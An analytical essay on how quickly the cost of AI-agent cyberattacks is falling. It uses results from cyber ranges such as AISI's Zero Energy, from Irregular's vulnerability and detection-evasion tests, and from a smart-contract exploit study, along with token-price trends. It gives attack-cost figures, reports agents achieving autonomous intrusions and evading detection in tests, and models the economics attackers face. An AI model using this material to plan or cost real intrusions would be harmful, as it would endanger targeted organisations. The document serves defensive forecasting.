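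Longer tasks clearly need more work. Even the successful attempts that used the fewest tokens follow the trend, so AISI suggests that the work itself sets a minimum number of tokens and that inefficiency doesn't fully explain the trend. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) provides similar evidence from mathematics. It uses problems from a website where people solve mathematical puzzles by writing programs, and compares the tokens that models generate per correct answer with the times of the five fastest human solvers. The study tested the prediction that models would search less efficiently on harder problems, making tokens rise faster than human time, but for most models tokens rose more slowly.

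Poor reliability limited the models on harder problems. Their chance of success fell roughly exponentially with the time people needed to solve a problem, dropping to 50% at only a few hours. However, the token comparison covers only problems that a model solved fairly reliably, so it leaves out those where the model would probably have wasted the most effort.

More work probably can't explain a curve as steep as the two-step rule. If tokens rise in proportion to human time, a 32-fold increase in tokens over ten steps means 32 times as much work. An expert needs 20 hours for the whole range, so the first 16 steps would have to take less than 40 minutes for the next ten to multiply the total work by 32. If tokens rise with human time to the power of 0.7, the first 16 would have to take less than ten minutes. Such short times are very unlikely for half the steps of an attack that includes stealing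 credentials and moving between machines.

Wasted search is a better explanation for the steep part. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares continuing one long session with starting new ones. It rates the agents' solutions on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If an agent makes ten times as many independent attempts, the best of them will beat the best of the original number with odds of ten to one. Starting new sessions therefore gains 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens.

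At first, continuing a session improved results more than starting new ones. But the gains from continuing eventually slowed for all four agent systems in the study, and after a point that varied by system and task, new sessions helped more. This would be expected if agents in long sessions often persist with a poor approach. The pattern may not hold for attacks, though, because the tests measured the quality of solutions, whereas an intruder either reaches the database or doesn't.

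Newer models seem to waste less in this way. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget among shorter runs helped newer models less than older ones on all five tests, none of which involved cybersecurity. On a set of command-line tasks, Opus 4.6 did better with a single long run than with several shorter ones.

An attacker may also waste fewer tokens by restarting a stuck agent without restarting the intrusion. If an agent has stolen a password from the clerk's laptop and then spent 20 million tokens on a dead end, the attacker can give the password to a new agent to try something else. The original foothold still works as long as nobody at the wholesaler has noticed it. The average curves for The Last Ones come from single runs, so they may overstate what a patient attacker would pay for the later steps.

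Rereading uses up part of the token budget, but its effect is limited because the agents on The Last Ones compact their history. If each action adds 1,000 tokens and compaction starts at 130,000 tokens, the threshold McFadyen and colleagues used in their other tests, the agent takes 130 actions before the first compaction and reads about 8.5 million tokens. The first 65 actions use about 2.1 million of these and the next 65 about 6.4 million, so the earliest steps of an attack do use fewer tokens.

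After compaction, the history is short again and the cycle repeats. A budget of 100 million tokens would allow roughly 1,500 actions, with about as many in the second 50 million as in the first. Rereading could therefore cause diminishing returns over the first few million tokens but not over the tens of millions that follow. Compaction could still waste tokens in another way, if the summary left out a password or a failed approach that the agent then had to rediscover.

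On this evidence, the work required sets the minimum cost, and most of the steep rise above that minimum comes from stalls and wasted search. The minimum is likely to remain, but a better model or a well-timed restart can remove much of the waste.

### The cost of getting in

Neither The Last Ones nor Cooling Tower includes breaking into the network, which may cost more than all the other stages. Rodriguez and colleagues estimated what each stage of the Cyberattack Chain costs a human attacker. They chose 13 attacks with exceptionally high impact, including Stuxnet, NotPetya and the Equifax data breach. Ten offensive security experts at Google estimated how many days a colleague of median skill would need to repeat each stage without AI. The researchers converted this time into money at $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

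| Stage | Average share of resources | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 19% | 7 | $44,800 |
| Weaponization | 36% | 9 | $206,700 |
| Delivery | 8% | 4 | $15,800 |
| Exploitation | 10% | 4 | $19,300 |
| Installation | 3% | 2 | $8,300 |
| Command and control | 6% | 3 | $17,300 |
| Actions on objectives | 18% | 5 | $525,000 |

The first four stages, which end when the attacker's code runs on a machine, took almost three-quarters of the resources. Weaponization alone took the equivalent of about five months of an expert's time. The $525,000 average for actions on objectives is misleading because one attack, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, accounts for most of it. Without SolarWinds, that stage averages $16,500 and its share falls to 11%.

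These figures are evidence against the idea that moving deeper into a network always costs more than getting in, but famous attacks are a poor sample of ordinary crime. Weaponization can also include writing code that runs deep inside the network, so some of its cost may belong to the later stages. In the sample's major data breaches, which are more like the theft from the wholesaler, the bottlenecks were spread more evenly across the stages.

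The estimates also assume that humans do the work, and an agent's costs may be distributed differently. Five months is roughly 800 working hours, or 40 times as long as The Last Ones. If AISI's power law held for work that long, which is a very long extrapolation, weaponization would need about 13 to 40 times as many tokens. The nearest evidence AISI cites comes from MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. In that test, one model used up to a billion tokens to make progress on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks.

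### Finding flaws in real software

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* tests agents on current databases, browsers, phones and other real systems, with their usual protections where the test environment supports them. Irregular plants no flaws in these systems and doesn't tell the agent where to look. The agent must achieve a fixed objective, such as reading a protected file, and prove it by retrieving a hidden value. Before testing, Irregular predicts each challenge's difficulty from features such as the system's complexity, the strength of its protections and how closely researchers have already examined it.

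Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's success rate was 63% on Easy challenges, 30% on Medium and 39% on Hard, and neither model solved any Elite challenges. The predicted difficulties are evidently rough, since Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Some challenges also use old software versions with publicly known flaws, so not every success involved a new discovery.

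Astra found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used open-source database system that affected the latest release at the time. An attacker who can reach the database server over the network could use this flaw to run commands on the server and read its data. At the wholesaler, such a flaw might let an agent on the clerk's laptop go straight to the database server without stealing anyone's credentials. An expensive discovery can therefore replace several later stages, which makes it hard to say which stage a given token was used for.

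The same model did much better on simulated attacks. Astra succeeded in an average of 59% of runs across Irregular's ten long, multi-stage scenarios, and completed nine of the scenarios at least once. It also succeeded every time in a set of narrower network attack simulations. These results suggest that breaking into current, well-protected software is now harder for a leading agent than moving through a poorly defended network. The results are weaker evidence about cost, because the tests differ in many ways and Irregular gives no dollar figures.

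Astra improved on Sol in nearly everything except avoiding detection, where it succeeded in 52% of Irregular's evasion tests, hardly better than Sol's 51%. An intruder has to avoid detection for as long as the attack lasts, so on a network with active defenders the later stages could cost considerably more than The Last Ones suggests.

Many attackers also do not need a new flaw. The attacker in the wholesaler example got in by sending a clerk a convincing email, and others use stolen passwords or flaws that the victim has not yet fixed. Getting in is then cheap, and most of the cost comes afterwards. A new flaw matters most when there is no easier way in.

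Even an expensive flaw may add little to the cost of each attack, because attackers can reuse it at least until the software's maker fixes it and customers install the update. Rodriguez and colleagues estimate that weaponization cost $206,700, which comes to about $207 per victim if spread over 1,000 victims. The wholesaler's passwords and the route to its database are useless against any other company, so the attacker has to pay for those stages again with each victim. For a criminal with many targets, the later stages can therefore cost more per intrusion than the way in, even if the way in cost far more to develop. But a government that weaponizes a flaw to attack a single well-defended ministry can't spread the cost over other victims.

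## How quickly have newer models made attacks cheaper?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra about 75 days later, on 17 November, the date of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). AISI ran both models on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, and the median cost of breaking into the network fell from $429 to $168. This evidence is unusually direct because the tester and the network were the same and there is a dollar figure for each model.

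### Zero Energy

AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, a simulation of the IT network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build the range and that the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity agency, reviewed its design. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the network as threat-modelled, meaning that the designers worked out beforehand how someone might attack it. In AISI's earlier ranges, the designers had left a weak route for agents to find, but in Zero Energy an agent had to find one that nobody had put there.

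| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Many headlines used the figures from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run cost more than three times as much. Some coverage also compared the five hours with the five months. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time needed to pass the test with the time needed to build it. Nobody has published how long human attackers would take.

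Every completed run succeeded, so the expected cost per success is the average cost of a run. That average is probably higher than the median, because a few long runs raise an average much more than a median. If the costs are as spread out as the gap between $50 and $168 suggests, the average for GPT-6.2 Astra might be around $220.

The two Astra models also formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen agents do in its ranges before. This kind of work uses many tokens. With the mix of tokens assumed earlier (97% cached input, 2% new input and 1% output), $168 would buy about 170 million tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's limit on The Last Ones was 100 million. If the mix is roughly right, most of these runs would have failed under that limit.

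The $168 figure is a poor estimate of what a criminal would pay. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test, whereas OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and vets people who want fewer restrictions. A misconfiguration also gave the agents more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login credentials but effectively started with a foothold, so the $168 mostly covers the later stages of an attack. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

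The network had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding. It was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the agents fewer ways in but also less to search. The recorded times include delays from a safety monitor, so the agents were somewhat faster than the table shows. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because the same models might achieve more with better prompting or more tokens. That floor refers to the models' capability, and an attack on a defended network could still cost well over $168.

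Most of these limits matter less for the comparison between the two models, which faced the same network with the same head start.

### Where the saving came from

The median cost fell by a factor of 429/168, or about 2.6. Part of the drop came from cheaper tokens, because OpenAI charges 20% less for GPT-6.2 Astra than it did for GPT-6 Astra. If AISI calculated its costs from list prices, the price cut accounts for a factor of 1.25, and the remaining factor of about 2 comes from how the model used tokens.

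That factor of 2 could come from shorter runs, a cheaper mix of tokens, or both. An output token from GPT-6.2 Astra costs 100 times as much as a cached input token, so a model that writes less can be much cheaper even if it reads just as much. For the same total number of tokens, a run would cost 29% less if output fell from 2% of tokens to 1% and cached input made up the difference. The published medians don't show how much of the saving came from each.

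The split also assumes that every rate fell by the same 20%. Suppose GPT-6 Astra's cached input had cost $1.00 per million tokens, a tenth of its input price, instead of the $0.50 that a uniform cut implies. With the token mix used above, the change in prices would then explain a factor of about 1.7, and the model's use of tokens only about 1.5. Long runs consist mostly of cached input, so the cached rate strongly affects any such estimate.

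The attack also became 2.8 times as fast, which cheaper tokens can't explain. GPT-6 Astra spent about $10.10 per hour in a typical run and GPT-6.2 Astra about $10.90. Since each token cost 20% less, the newer model must have used about 35% more tokens per hour, weighting each token by its price. Using half as many tokens and processing them 35% faster together account for the speedup. This calculation is rough because it divides one median by another and the safety monitor may have delayed the two models differently. But it suggests that most of the speedup came from using fewer tokens.

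### Why one pair of models can't give an annual rate

This result implies a yearly trend only if the cost keeps falling at the same rate. A cost that falls by a factor of r in d days would then fall by a factor of r^(365/d) in a year. With r = 2.55 and d = 75, the exponent is about 4.9 and the annual factor is about 96. At that rate, an attack that cost $429 in September 2026 would cost less than $5 a year later.

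The exponent magnifies any error in r. Across GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs, the typical cost was more than three times that of the fastest run, a bigger difference than the one between the two models. If costs follow the usual skewed (lognormal) distribution with about the same spread for both models, and the fastest run was also the cheapest, a rough 95% interval for r is 1.2 to 5.5. Compounded over a year, that range gives a fall in cost of between about 2-fold and about 4,000-fold.

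The number of days is uncertain too, because a release date only shows when a company chose to sell a model. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release. In the spring, it found that a later version of Mythos Preview did much better than an earlier one, and concluded that notable improvements don't always require a new release. If the improvements in GPT-6.2 Astra took 120 days to develop, the annual factor would be 17 instead of 96.

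Comparing a different pair of models could show costs rising. According to *‘Expensive AF’* (2026), a round-up of users' complaints by the critical blog The AI Downside, GPT-6 Astra launched at about 2.5 times the price per token of the model it replaced. After the 20% cut, GPT-6.2 Astra costs about twice as much per token as that older model. For a simple attack that all these models can complete with the same number of tokens, an attacker who always bought the newest model would have paid more in November than in August.

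An improvement on one network also does not mean an improvement on every attack. AISI found that newer models did better than their predecessors on average but worse on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests. The result on Zero Energy is good evidence that the cost of a difficult attack can more than halve within three months. Testers would need to try several generations of models from several developers on many networks to learn how often that happens. AISI expects to test other developers' models on Zero Energy.

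### Cyber time horizons

AISI has tracked the time horizons of a longer series of models on shorter tasks. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

To estimate the doubling time, AISI first assigns a human completion time to each task in its suite. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs each model on the tasks and finds the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which its fitted success rate is 80%. AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each date and calculates the doubling time from the curve's growth rate.

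In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated that they had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Over a year, an 8-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 2.8, while a 4.7-month one multiplies it by 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which came later, were both well above either trend. In its work on open-weight models, AISI counts these two models among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen since it began testing.

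The February estimate of the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model is left out. METR's results on software tasks, which test a related but broader skill, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over a similar period.

It is harder to say how far the two newest models exceeded the trend. Mythos Preview completed the suite's six longest tasks on every attempt within the limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. When a model almost never fails, the tests can show that its horizon is long but not how long. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend. Models also solved Zero Energy on its first use, although it was supposed to provide a harder test for some time. According to Thesis9, AISI has repeatedly had to raise its forecasts this year.

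### From longer tasks to cheaper ones

A time horizon measures task length rather than cost, but the two are related when the token budget is fixed. If a newer model completes longer tasks with the same 2.5 million tokens, it must be doing more work per token.

The 80% horizons in the previous section allow a rough estimate of how much less computing newer models need. One recent model needed 50 million tokens to reach a horizon of about 4 hours. Frontier models reached 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. If the horizon grows as a power of the token budget between those two points, a frontier model would reach 4 hours with about 7 million tokens. The budget needed to complete a four-hour task 80% of the time therefore fell by a factor of about seven.

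This estimate compares token budgets rather than the tokens each run used, and many runs finish early. It also ignores the price per token. If the newer model's tokens cost 2.5 times as much, the sevenfold saving would shrink to slightly less than threefold. Even so, the estimate supports the result from Zero Energy, because it shows a large saving in tokens on a different kind of test and with a different comparison of models.

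### Why larger budgets show faster progress

The doubling time depends on how many tokens the tester allows. For models from the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, again assuming mostly cached input, the larger budget costs about $49 per run and the smaller about $2.50. The steeper trend is therefore more relevant to an attacker who can afford $49 per attempt.

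The slope can change with newer models. Suppose an older model's horizon rises from 15 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to only 30 minutes with 50 million, because it soon runs out of approaches to try. With the same increase in tokens, a newer model's horizon rises from 2 hours to 14, roughly as it does for AISI's frontier models.

| Budget | Older model | Newer model | Doublings between them |
|---|---|---|---|
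| 2.5 million tokens | 15 minutes | 2 hours | 3.0 |
| 50 million tokens | 30 minutes | 14 hours | 4.8 |

Both rows cover the same period, but the second has 60% more doublings. A small token budget limits the newer model much more than the older one because it cuts off long tasks, which need more tokens and which only the newer model could have finished.

According to AISI, newer models use a large budget better in three ways: they solve harder tasks, succeed more consistently on the tasks they can solve, and solve some tasks with fewer tokens. Only the last two make an existing attack cheaper. Much of the faster progress at large budgets may come from solving harder tasks, which lets agents carry out new attacks.

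Newer models gained more from extra tokens in several kinds of test, so the direction of the effect is well supported, but the 60% figure could change considerably with longer tasks. The frontier horizon of 14 hours depends on the shape of the fitted curve beyond the suite's longest task, and AISI had earlier found success rates without the 2.5-million-token limit too high to calculate horizons at all. If the 60% applied to the whole period since late 2024, a doubling time of 4.7 months would become 2.9 months, and horizons would grow 17-fold in a year instead of sixfold, but the estimate is too uncertain to support that conclusion.

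### Fewer tokens per successful exploit

Anthropic measured token efficiency more directly in *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits* (December 2025). A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and often controls money, so a flaw in one can let a thief take the money immediately. In the study, agents attacked simulated copies of 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Across four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens used in a successful exploit fell by about 70% in under six months. An attacker could therefore carry out about 3.4 times as many successful exploits with the same number of tokens.

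If that fall took a full six months, the token count halved about every three and a half months. On Zero Energy, the factor of 2 from better use of tokens took about two and a half months. The two rates are surprisingly close for such different tasks, but each is based on one company's models over a short period.

The study's other experiment shows why tokens per successful exploit can be a misleading guide to cost. The researchers had GPT-5 examine 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws, at an average cost of $1.22 each. It found two exploitable flaws for a total of $3,476, or $1,738 per success, and nearly all of that money went on contracts where it found nothing. A model that used 70% fewer tokens in its successful runs, but just as many in its failures, would have saved almost nothing. To make this kind of search much cheaper, a newer model has to stop sooner on contracts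 without flaws or find more of the flaws that exist.

Failed runs account for less of the cost of intrusions once an agent reliably succeeds. Every completed run on Zero Energy succeeded, so the saving in successful runs was the whole saving. The smart contract results are also weaker evidence about networks because the agent could study the target code from the start and didn't have to find other machines, steal credentials or keep a foothold.

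### Cheaper attacks and newly possible ones

GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July, failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra solved it for $429. Nobody knows what the attack would have cost with Sol, or whether Sol could have done it at any price, so this can't be counted as a price cut.

AISI acknowledges that Sol might have needed only more time, more tokens or a different prompt. Suppose that Sol would succeed in 1% of runs and that each run cost $400 (both figures are invented). The expected cost per success would be $40,000, and there would be an 89% chance that twelve runs all failed. The change from Sol to Astra would then be a 93-fold fall in cost. But twelve failures are also consistent with Sol having no chance of success, in which case the change would be a new ability.

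More testing can sometimes show whether money or skill is the obstacle. GPT-5.5 could not reliably solve one long task within 2.5 million tokens but solved it every time without the limit, so the obstacle was money. If a model's success rate stops rising as the budget grows, and repeated runs don't help either, the obstacle is more likely to be skill. AISI is developing a way to define the smallest budget that gives an informative result, by checking whether larger budgets still let the model solve harder tasks.

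The difference affects how long defenders have to prepare. In the earlier example, an attack that costs eight times what the attacker will pay stays too expensive for 18 months if its cost halves every six. That calculation assumes a smooth decline. If a model that needs a tenth of the tokens comes out after four months at the same price per token, the cost immediately falls to about half of what the attacker will pay, and defenders lose the other 14 months. For an attack that no agent can yet complete, there is no starting cost to calculate from. Cheaper tokens would bring that attack closer only if money was the obstacle, while a new model could make it affordable on the day of its release.

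The newest model may be poor value for attacks that older models already complete. In Irregular's narrower network attack simulations, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 94% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 100%. If each run cost the same, Astra's higher success rate would reduce the expected cost per success by only 6%. But Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token, so it would be cheaper only if it used less than about 43% as many tokens per run. An attacker might sensibly keep using Sol for easy targets but would have little choice except to pay for Astra to break into a network like Zero Energy.

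Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra solved one scenario that no OpenAI model had solved before, but it did not succeed against fully hardened targets. AISI's network was also hardened, in that experts had reviewed its design and found no obvious way in, so the word evidently covers very different levels of protection. The targets that Astra failed against in Irregular's tests have no measured cost per success, and a halving of the cost on easier networks doesn't show when models will start to succeed against them.

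## How fast is the price of a given capability falling?

The Zero Energy result compares two models on one network over one autumn. Price data cover hundreds of models over several years, but almost none concern hacking. People also use "the price of AI" to mean three different things.

### Three prices

The list price of the newest model is what a developer charges per token for its best product. It can rise while other prices fall, as it did when GPT-6 Astra replaced GPT-5.6 Sol.

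The average price is what buyers pay per million tokens across all the models they use. It changes when customers switch models, even if no provider changes its prices. Suppose frontier models cost $1.50 per million tokens and ordinary ones 30 cents (invented prices). If the frontier share of usage drops from 53% to 45%, the average falls from about 94 cents to 84 cents.

The price at fixed capability is the lowest price at which anyone can buy a given level of performance from any model. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites an estimate from Stanford's AI Index that GPT-3.5-level performance cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. This price could fall even if OpenAI never cut the price of GPT-3.5, because newer and smaller models could match its performance.

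An attacker who breaks into many poorly defended wholesalers needs only the cheapest model that can do the job, so how quickly those attacks get cheaper depends on how quickly the price of a given capability falls. An attacker whose target can withstand every older model has to pay the newest model's list price for every token the attack uses. The average price, which news reports quote most often, matters little to either attacker.

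### Epoch AI's estimate

In 2025, Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, published the best-known estimate of how fast the price of a given capability is falling. For each of six benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), it took the score of a record-setting model as a threshold. It then picked out each model that reached the threshold at a lower price than any earlier model had, and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of those prices to get an annual rate of decline.

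The rates of price decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, fell 40-fold a year.

The highest rates are based on very little data. The 900-fold rate is for matching GPT-4o on the same science questions, and its line is fitted to four models released within seven months. The price fell about 60-fold in that time, from $7.50 to 12 cents per million tokens, and would have fallen 900-fold only if the decline had continued at the same pace for a year. Even the 40-fold rate depends on the fitted line. GPT-4 cost $37.50 in March 2023 and the cheapest model to match it cost 12 cents in December 2024, a fall of about 27-fold a year.

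Epoch AI also left out reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before answering, because they use so many more tokens that their price per token is misleading. Nearly all agents now run on reasoning models. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI acknowledged this problem in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), and said the older figures are also unusually vulnerable to developers training their models, deliberately or not, to do well on the benchmarks. Denain now estimates that the price of a given capability falls "very roughly" 5-fold to 10-fold a year. The rates of 40-fold and above are best treated as describing an earlier period, when models answered directly and the market was new.

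### Pricing the whole test

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT (2025) avoided the problem with reasoning models by calculating what each model cost to run on a whole benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens the model used by the lowest price any provider charged for it at the time. A model with cheaper tokens can therefore cost just as much if it needs more of them.

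They then fitted the equation

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × (score) + β₂ × (time),

with the score transformed so that a point gained near 100% counts for more than one gained near 50%. The coefficient β₂ gives the change in price over time for models with the same score. Their main results leave out any model that was both dearer and worse than an earlier one, since a sensible buyer would ignore it.

| Benchmark | Annual fall in price | 90% confidence interval | Price points |
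|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 13 |

The rate also depended strongly on the level of performance. On the science questions, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. If hacking follows the same pattern, an attack that only the best models can complete today will get cheaper much faster than one that weak models can already do, because the easier attack is already cheap.

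Open-weight models help show where the savings came from. Anyone can host them, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. Their prices fell about 4.6-fold a year on both the science and the mathematics tests. After allowing for cheaper hardware, Gundlach and colleagues attribute about 3-fold a year to better algorithms, by which they mean every technical improvement other than hardware. The data end in November 2025, before the price cuts of 2026.

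### Why price tiers give slower rates

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports far slower declines. Du sorted models into three tiers by price per million input tokens and fitted an exponential curve to each. The price halved every 1.10 years among economy models (under 50 cents), every 1.55 years among mid-tier ones (50 cents to $5), and every 3.59 years among flagships (over $5). The fits are weak, with time explaining 19% of the variation in the economy tier, 31% in the middle tier and 3% among flagships.

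Tiers are price bands, though, and a given capability becomes available in cheaper tiers over time. When a 40-cent model matches one that used to cost $30, the buyer saves 99% even if neither tier's price changes. Du's longest comparison crosses tiers, from GPT-3 at $60 in June 2020 to Gemini 2.0 Flash at 10 cents in February 2025. The price fell 600-fold, halving about every six months, and Gemini 2.0 Flash is also a far better model than GPT-3.

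Du's figures apply better to an attacker who always buys flagship models. Prices for those models showed almost no steady trend, so that attacker can't count on the price per token falling.

### Converting to halving times

If a price falls by a factor of r each year, it halves every 12 × ln 2 / ln r months.

| Annual fall | Halving time | Time for a $1,000 attack to cost $100 | Where the rate comes from |
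|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 13.2 months | 44 months | Du, economy tier |
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 25 months | Gundlach and colleagues, better algorithms alone |
| 5-fold | 5.2 months | 17 months | Denain, low end |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 12 months | Denain, high end |
| 40-fold | 2.3 months | 7.5 months | Epoch AI, GPT-4's level on science questions |
| 900-fold | 1.2 months | 4 months | Epoch AI, fastest series |

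The halving time changes much less than the annual rate. If the price falls 10-fold a year instead of 5-fold, the $100 attack comes only five months sooner, and a 900-fold annual fall brings it forward by only another eight months. Errors at the slow end matter more to defenders, because a 3-fold annual fall instead of a 5-fold one gives them eight more months.

### The market in 2026

Actual prices fall in jumps. PYMNTS reports that in summer 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, from $1 to 20 cents per million input tokens. For an attacker who could manage with Luna, that one cut equalled a year of decline at the 5-fold rate. OpenAI also cut the mid-tier GPT-5.6 Terra from $2.50 to $2, but it left the flagship, Sol, at $5, so an attacker who needed Sol saved nothing. Google halved the price of Gemini 3.6 Flash within weeks of launch, and Anthropic cancelled an increase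 it had already announced for Claude Sonnet 5.

Average prices also fell. Ramp, which handles corporate spending for American businesses, reports in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) that the effective price they pay per million tokens dropped 41%, from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September. In Roytburg's *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (2026), Ramp's chief economist attributes the drop partly to price cuts and partly to customers switching to simpler models. Some companies now steer staff away from frontier models by default.

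An index from the data company Silicon Data, which tracks the average price paid per million tokens, shows how much the starting date matters. The index nearly doubled between December 2025 and May 2026, according to 李 in *AI Token支出指数跌近20%，用户边际付费意愿或现降温迹象*. By the end of August it had fallen to 97 cents, less than half its peak, the Chinese news service 财联社 reported in *Token支出指数，自峰值已腰斩* (2026). The average price therefore fell sharply from May to August but barely changed from December to August. Silicon Data thinks the later decline may partly reflect a slower shift towards expensive closed models. Changes in which models people use can raise or lower the average even if the price of any given task stays the same.

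EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports the steepest decline, a 39% drop in one month in the average price weighted by tokens sold. Token use rose 79% and spending rose 8% over the same month. At that pace, prices would fall almost 380-fold in a year. EconoTimes interprets these numbers as a sign of sharper price competition, but a surge in the use of cheap models would also lower the weighted average, even if no model's price changed.

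### Ord and Denain on the cost of progress

Ord, who proposed the half-life model, doubts that better agents will be cheap to use. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) uses a METR chart of how long a task each model can complete for a given amount of money. Ord calculates an hourly rate for each agent by dividing the cost of a task at the model's 50% time horizon by the hours a human would need, and compares it with a software engineer's $120 an hour.

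At their most economical, the models cost between 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) and $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3). They cost far more near the limit of their ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task less than three times as long cost roughly 25 times as much. At its full horizon, o3 cost $350 an hour. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, and Ord concluded that new abilities may be too expensive to use when they first appear.

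Ord calls this moderate evidence. It covers few models, and the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates that may have been several times too high. The hourly rates may also overstate the cost of a typical success, because a budget large enough for the hardest tasks is more than most tasks need.

In a companion essay, Ord explains why costs might keep rising. Developers increasingly improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. Ord argues that this helps mainly by teaching the model to make good use of longer outputs, which the user pays for on every task. More training is also a poor substitute for longer outputs. In OpenAI's chart for its o1 model, 100 times as much computing at the time of use raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much computing for training raised it only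 from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, training would need 10,000 times as much computing to match the gain from computing at the time of use.

Denain agrees with Ord that harder tasks often need more steps and that the first models to complete them can be expensive, but disagrees about how long the expense lasts. Ord's comparison includes only models that were the best available when they came out, so it can't show what the same ability cost later. Denain expects that cost to fall because developers can train small models to imitate large ones (distillation), newer models reason more concisely, and hardware improves. Denain also thinks the 10,000-fold figure relies too heavily on slopes read from a chart with no numbers on its horizontal axis.

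Denain's main example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% accuracy. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low setting needed about 5 million. The number of tokens fell nearly 9-fold, but GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about 3-fold. A 3-fold drop in eight months is equivalent to about 5-fold a year.

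Both trends appear in Gundlach and colleagues' data. The price of a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. These trends are compatible if the last few points of a score take far more computing. If tokens become 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as many, reaching it costs 10 times as much as reaching the previous record did.

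The share of progress that depends on higher spending varies by subject. On the science questions, holding the cost of the test constant removes about half the apparent progress. On software repairs and mathematics, the best models improved only 12% to 14% faster than the cost-adjusted trend. Software repairs are the closest of the three to hacking, so Ord's argument may be weaker for hacking, but the comparison includes only five record-setting models.

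Ord's argument applies to the first intrusion of a new kind, and Denain's applies to every later one. Ord expects costs to fall after a new ability appears, and says only that people would have to wait. If a new kind of attack costs $5,000 at first and most criminals would pay no more than $500, the price would take 12 to 17 months to fall that far at Denain's rates.

### Do these rates apply to agents that run for hours?

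The estimates based on science and mathematics questions involve a different kind of work from an attack. When a model reasons through a short question, most of the cost is output, whereas an intruding agent's tokens are mostly cached input. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, a million tokens cost $16 under Epoch AI's standard weighting of three input tokens to one output token, but about $1 under the mix assumed earlier for an attack, 97% of which is cached.

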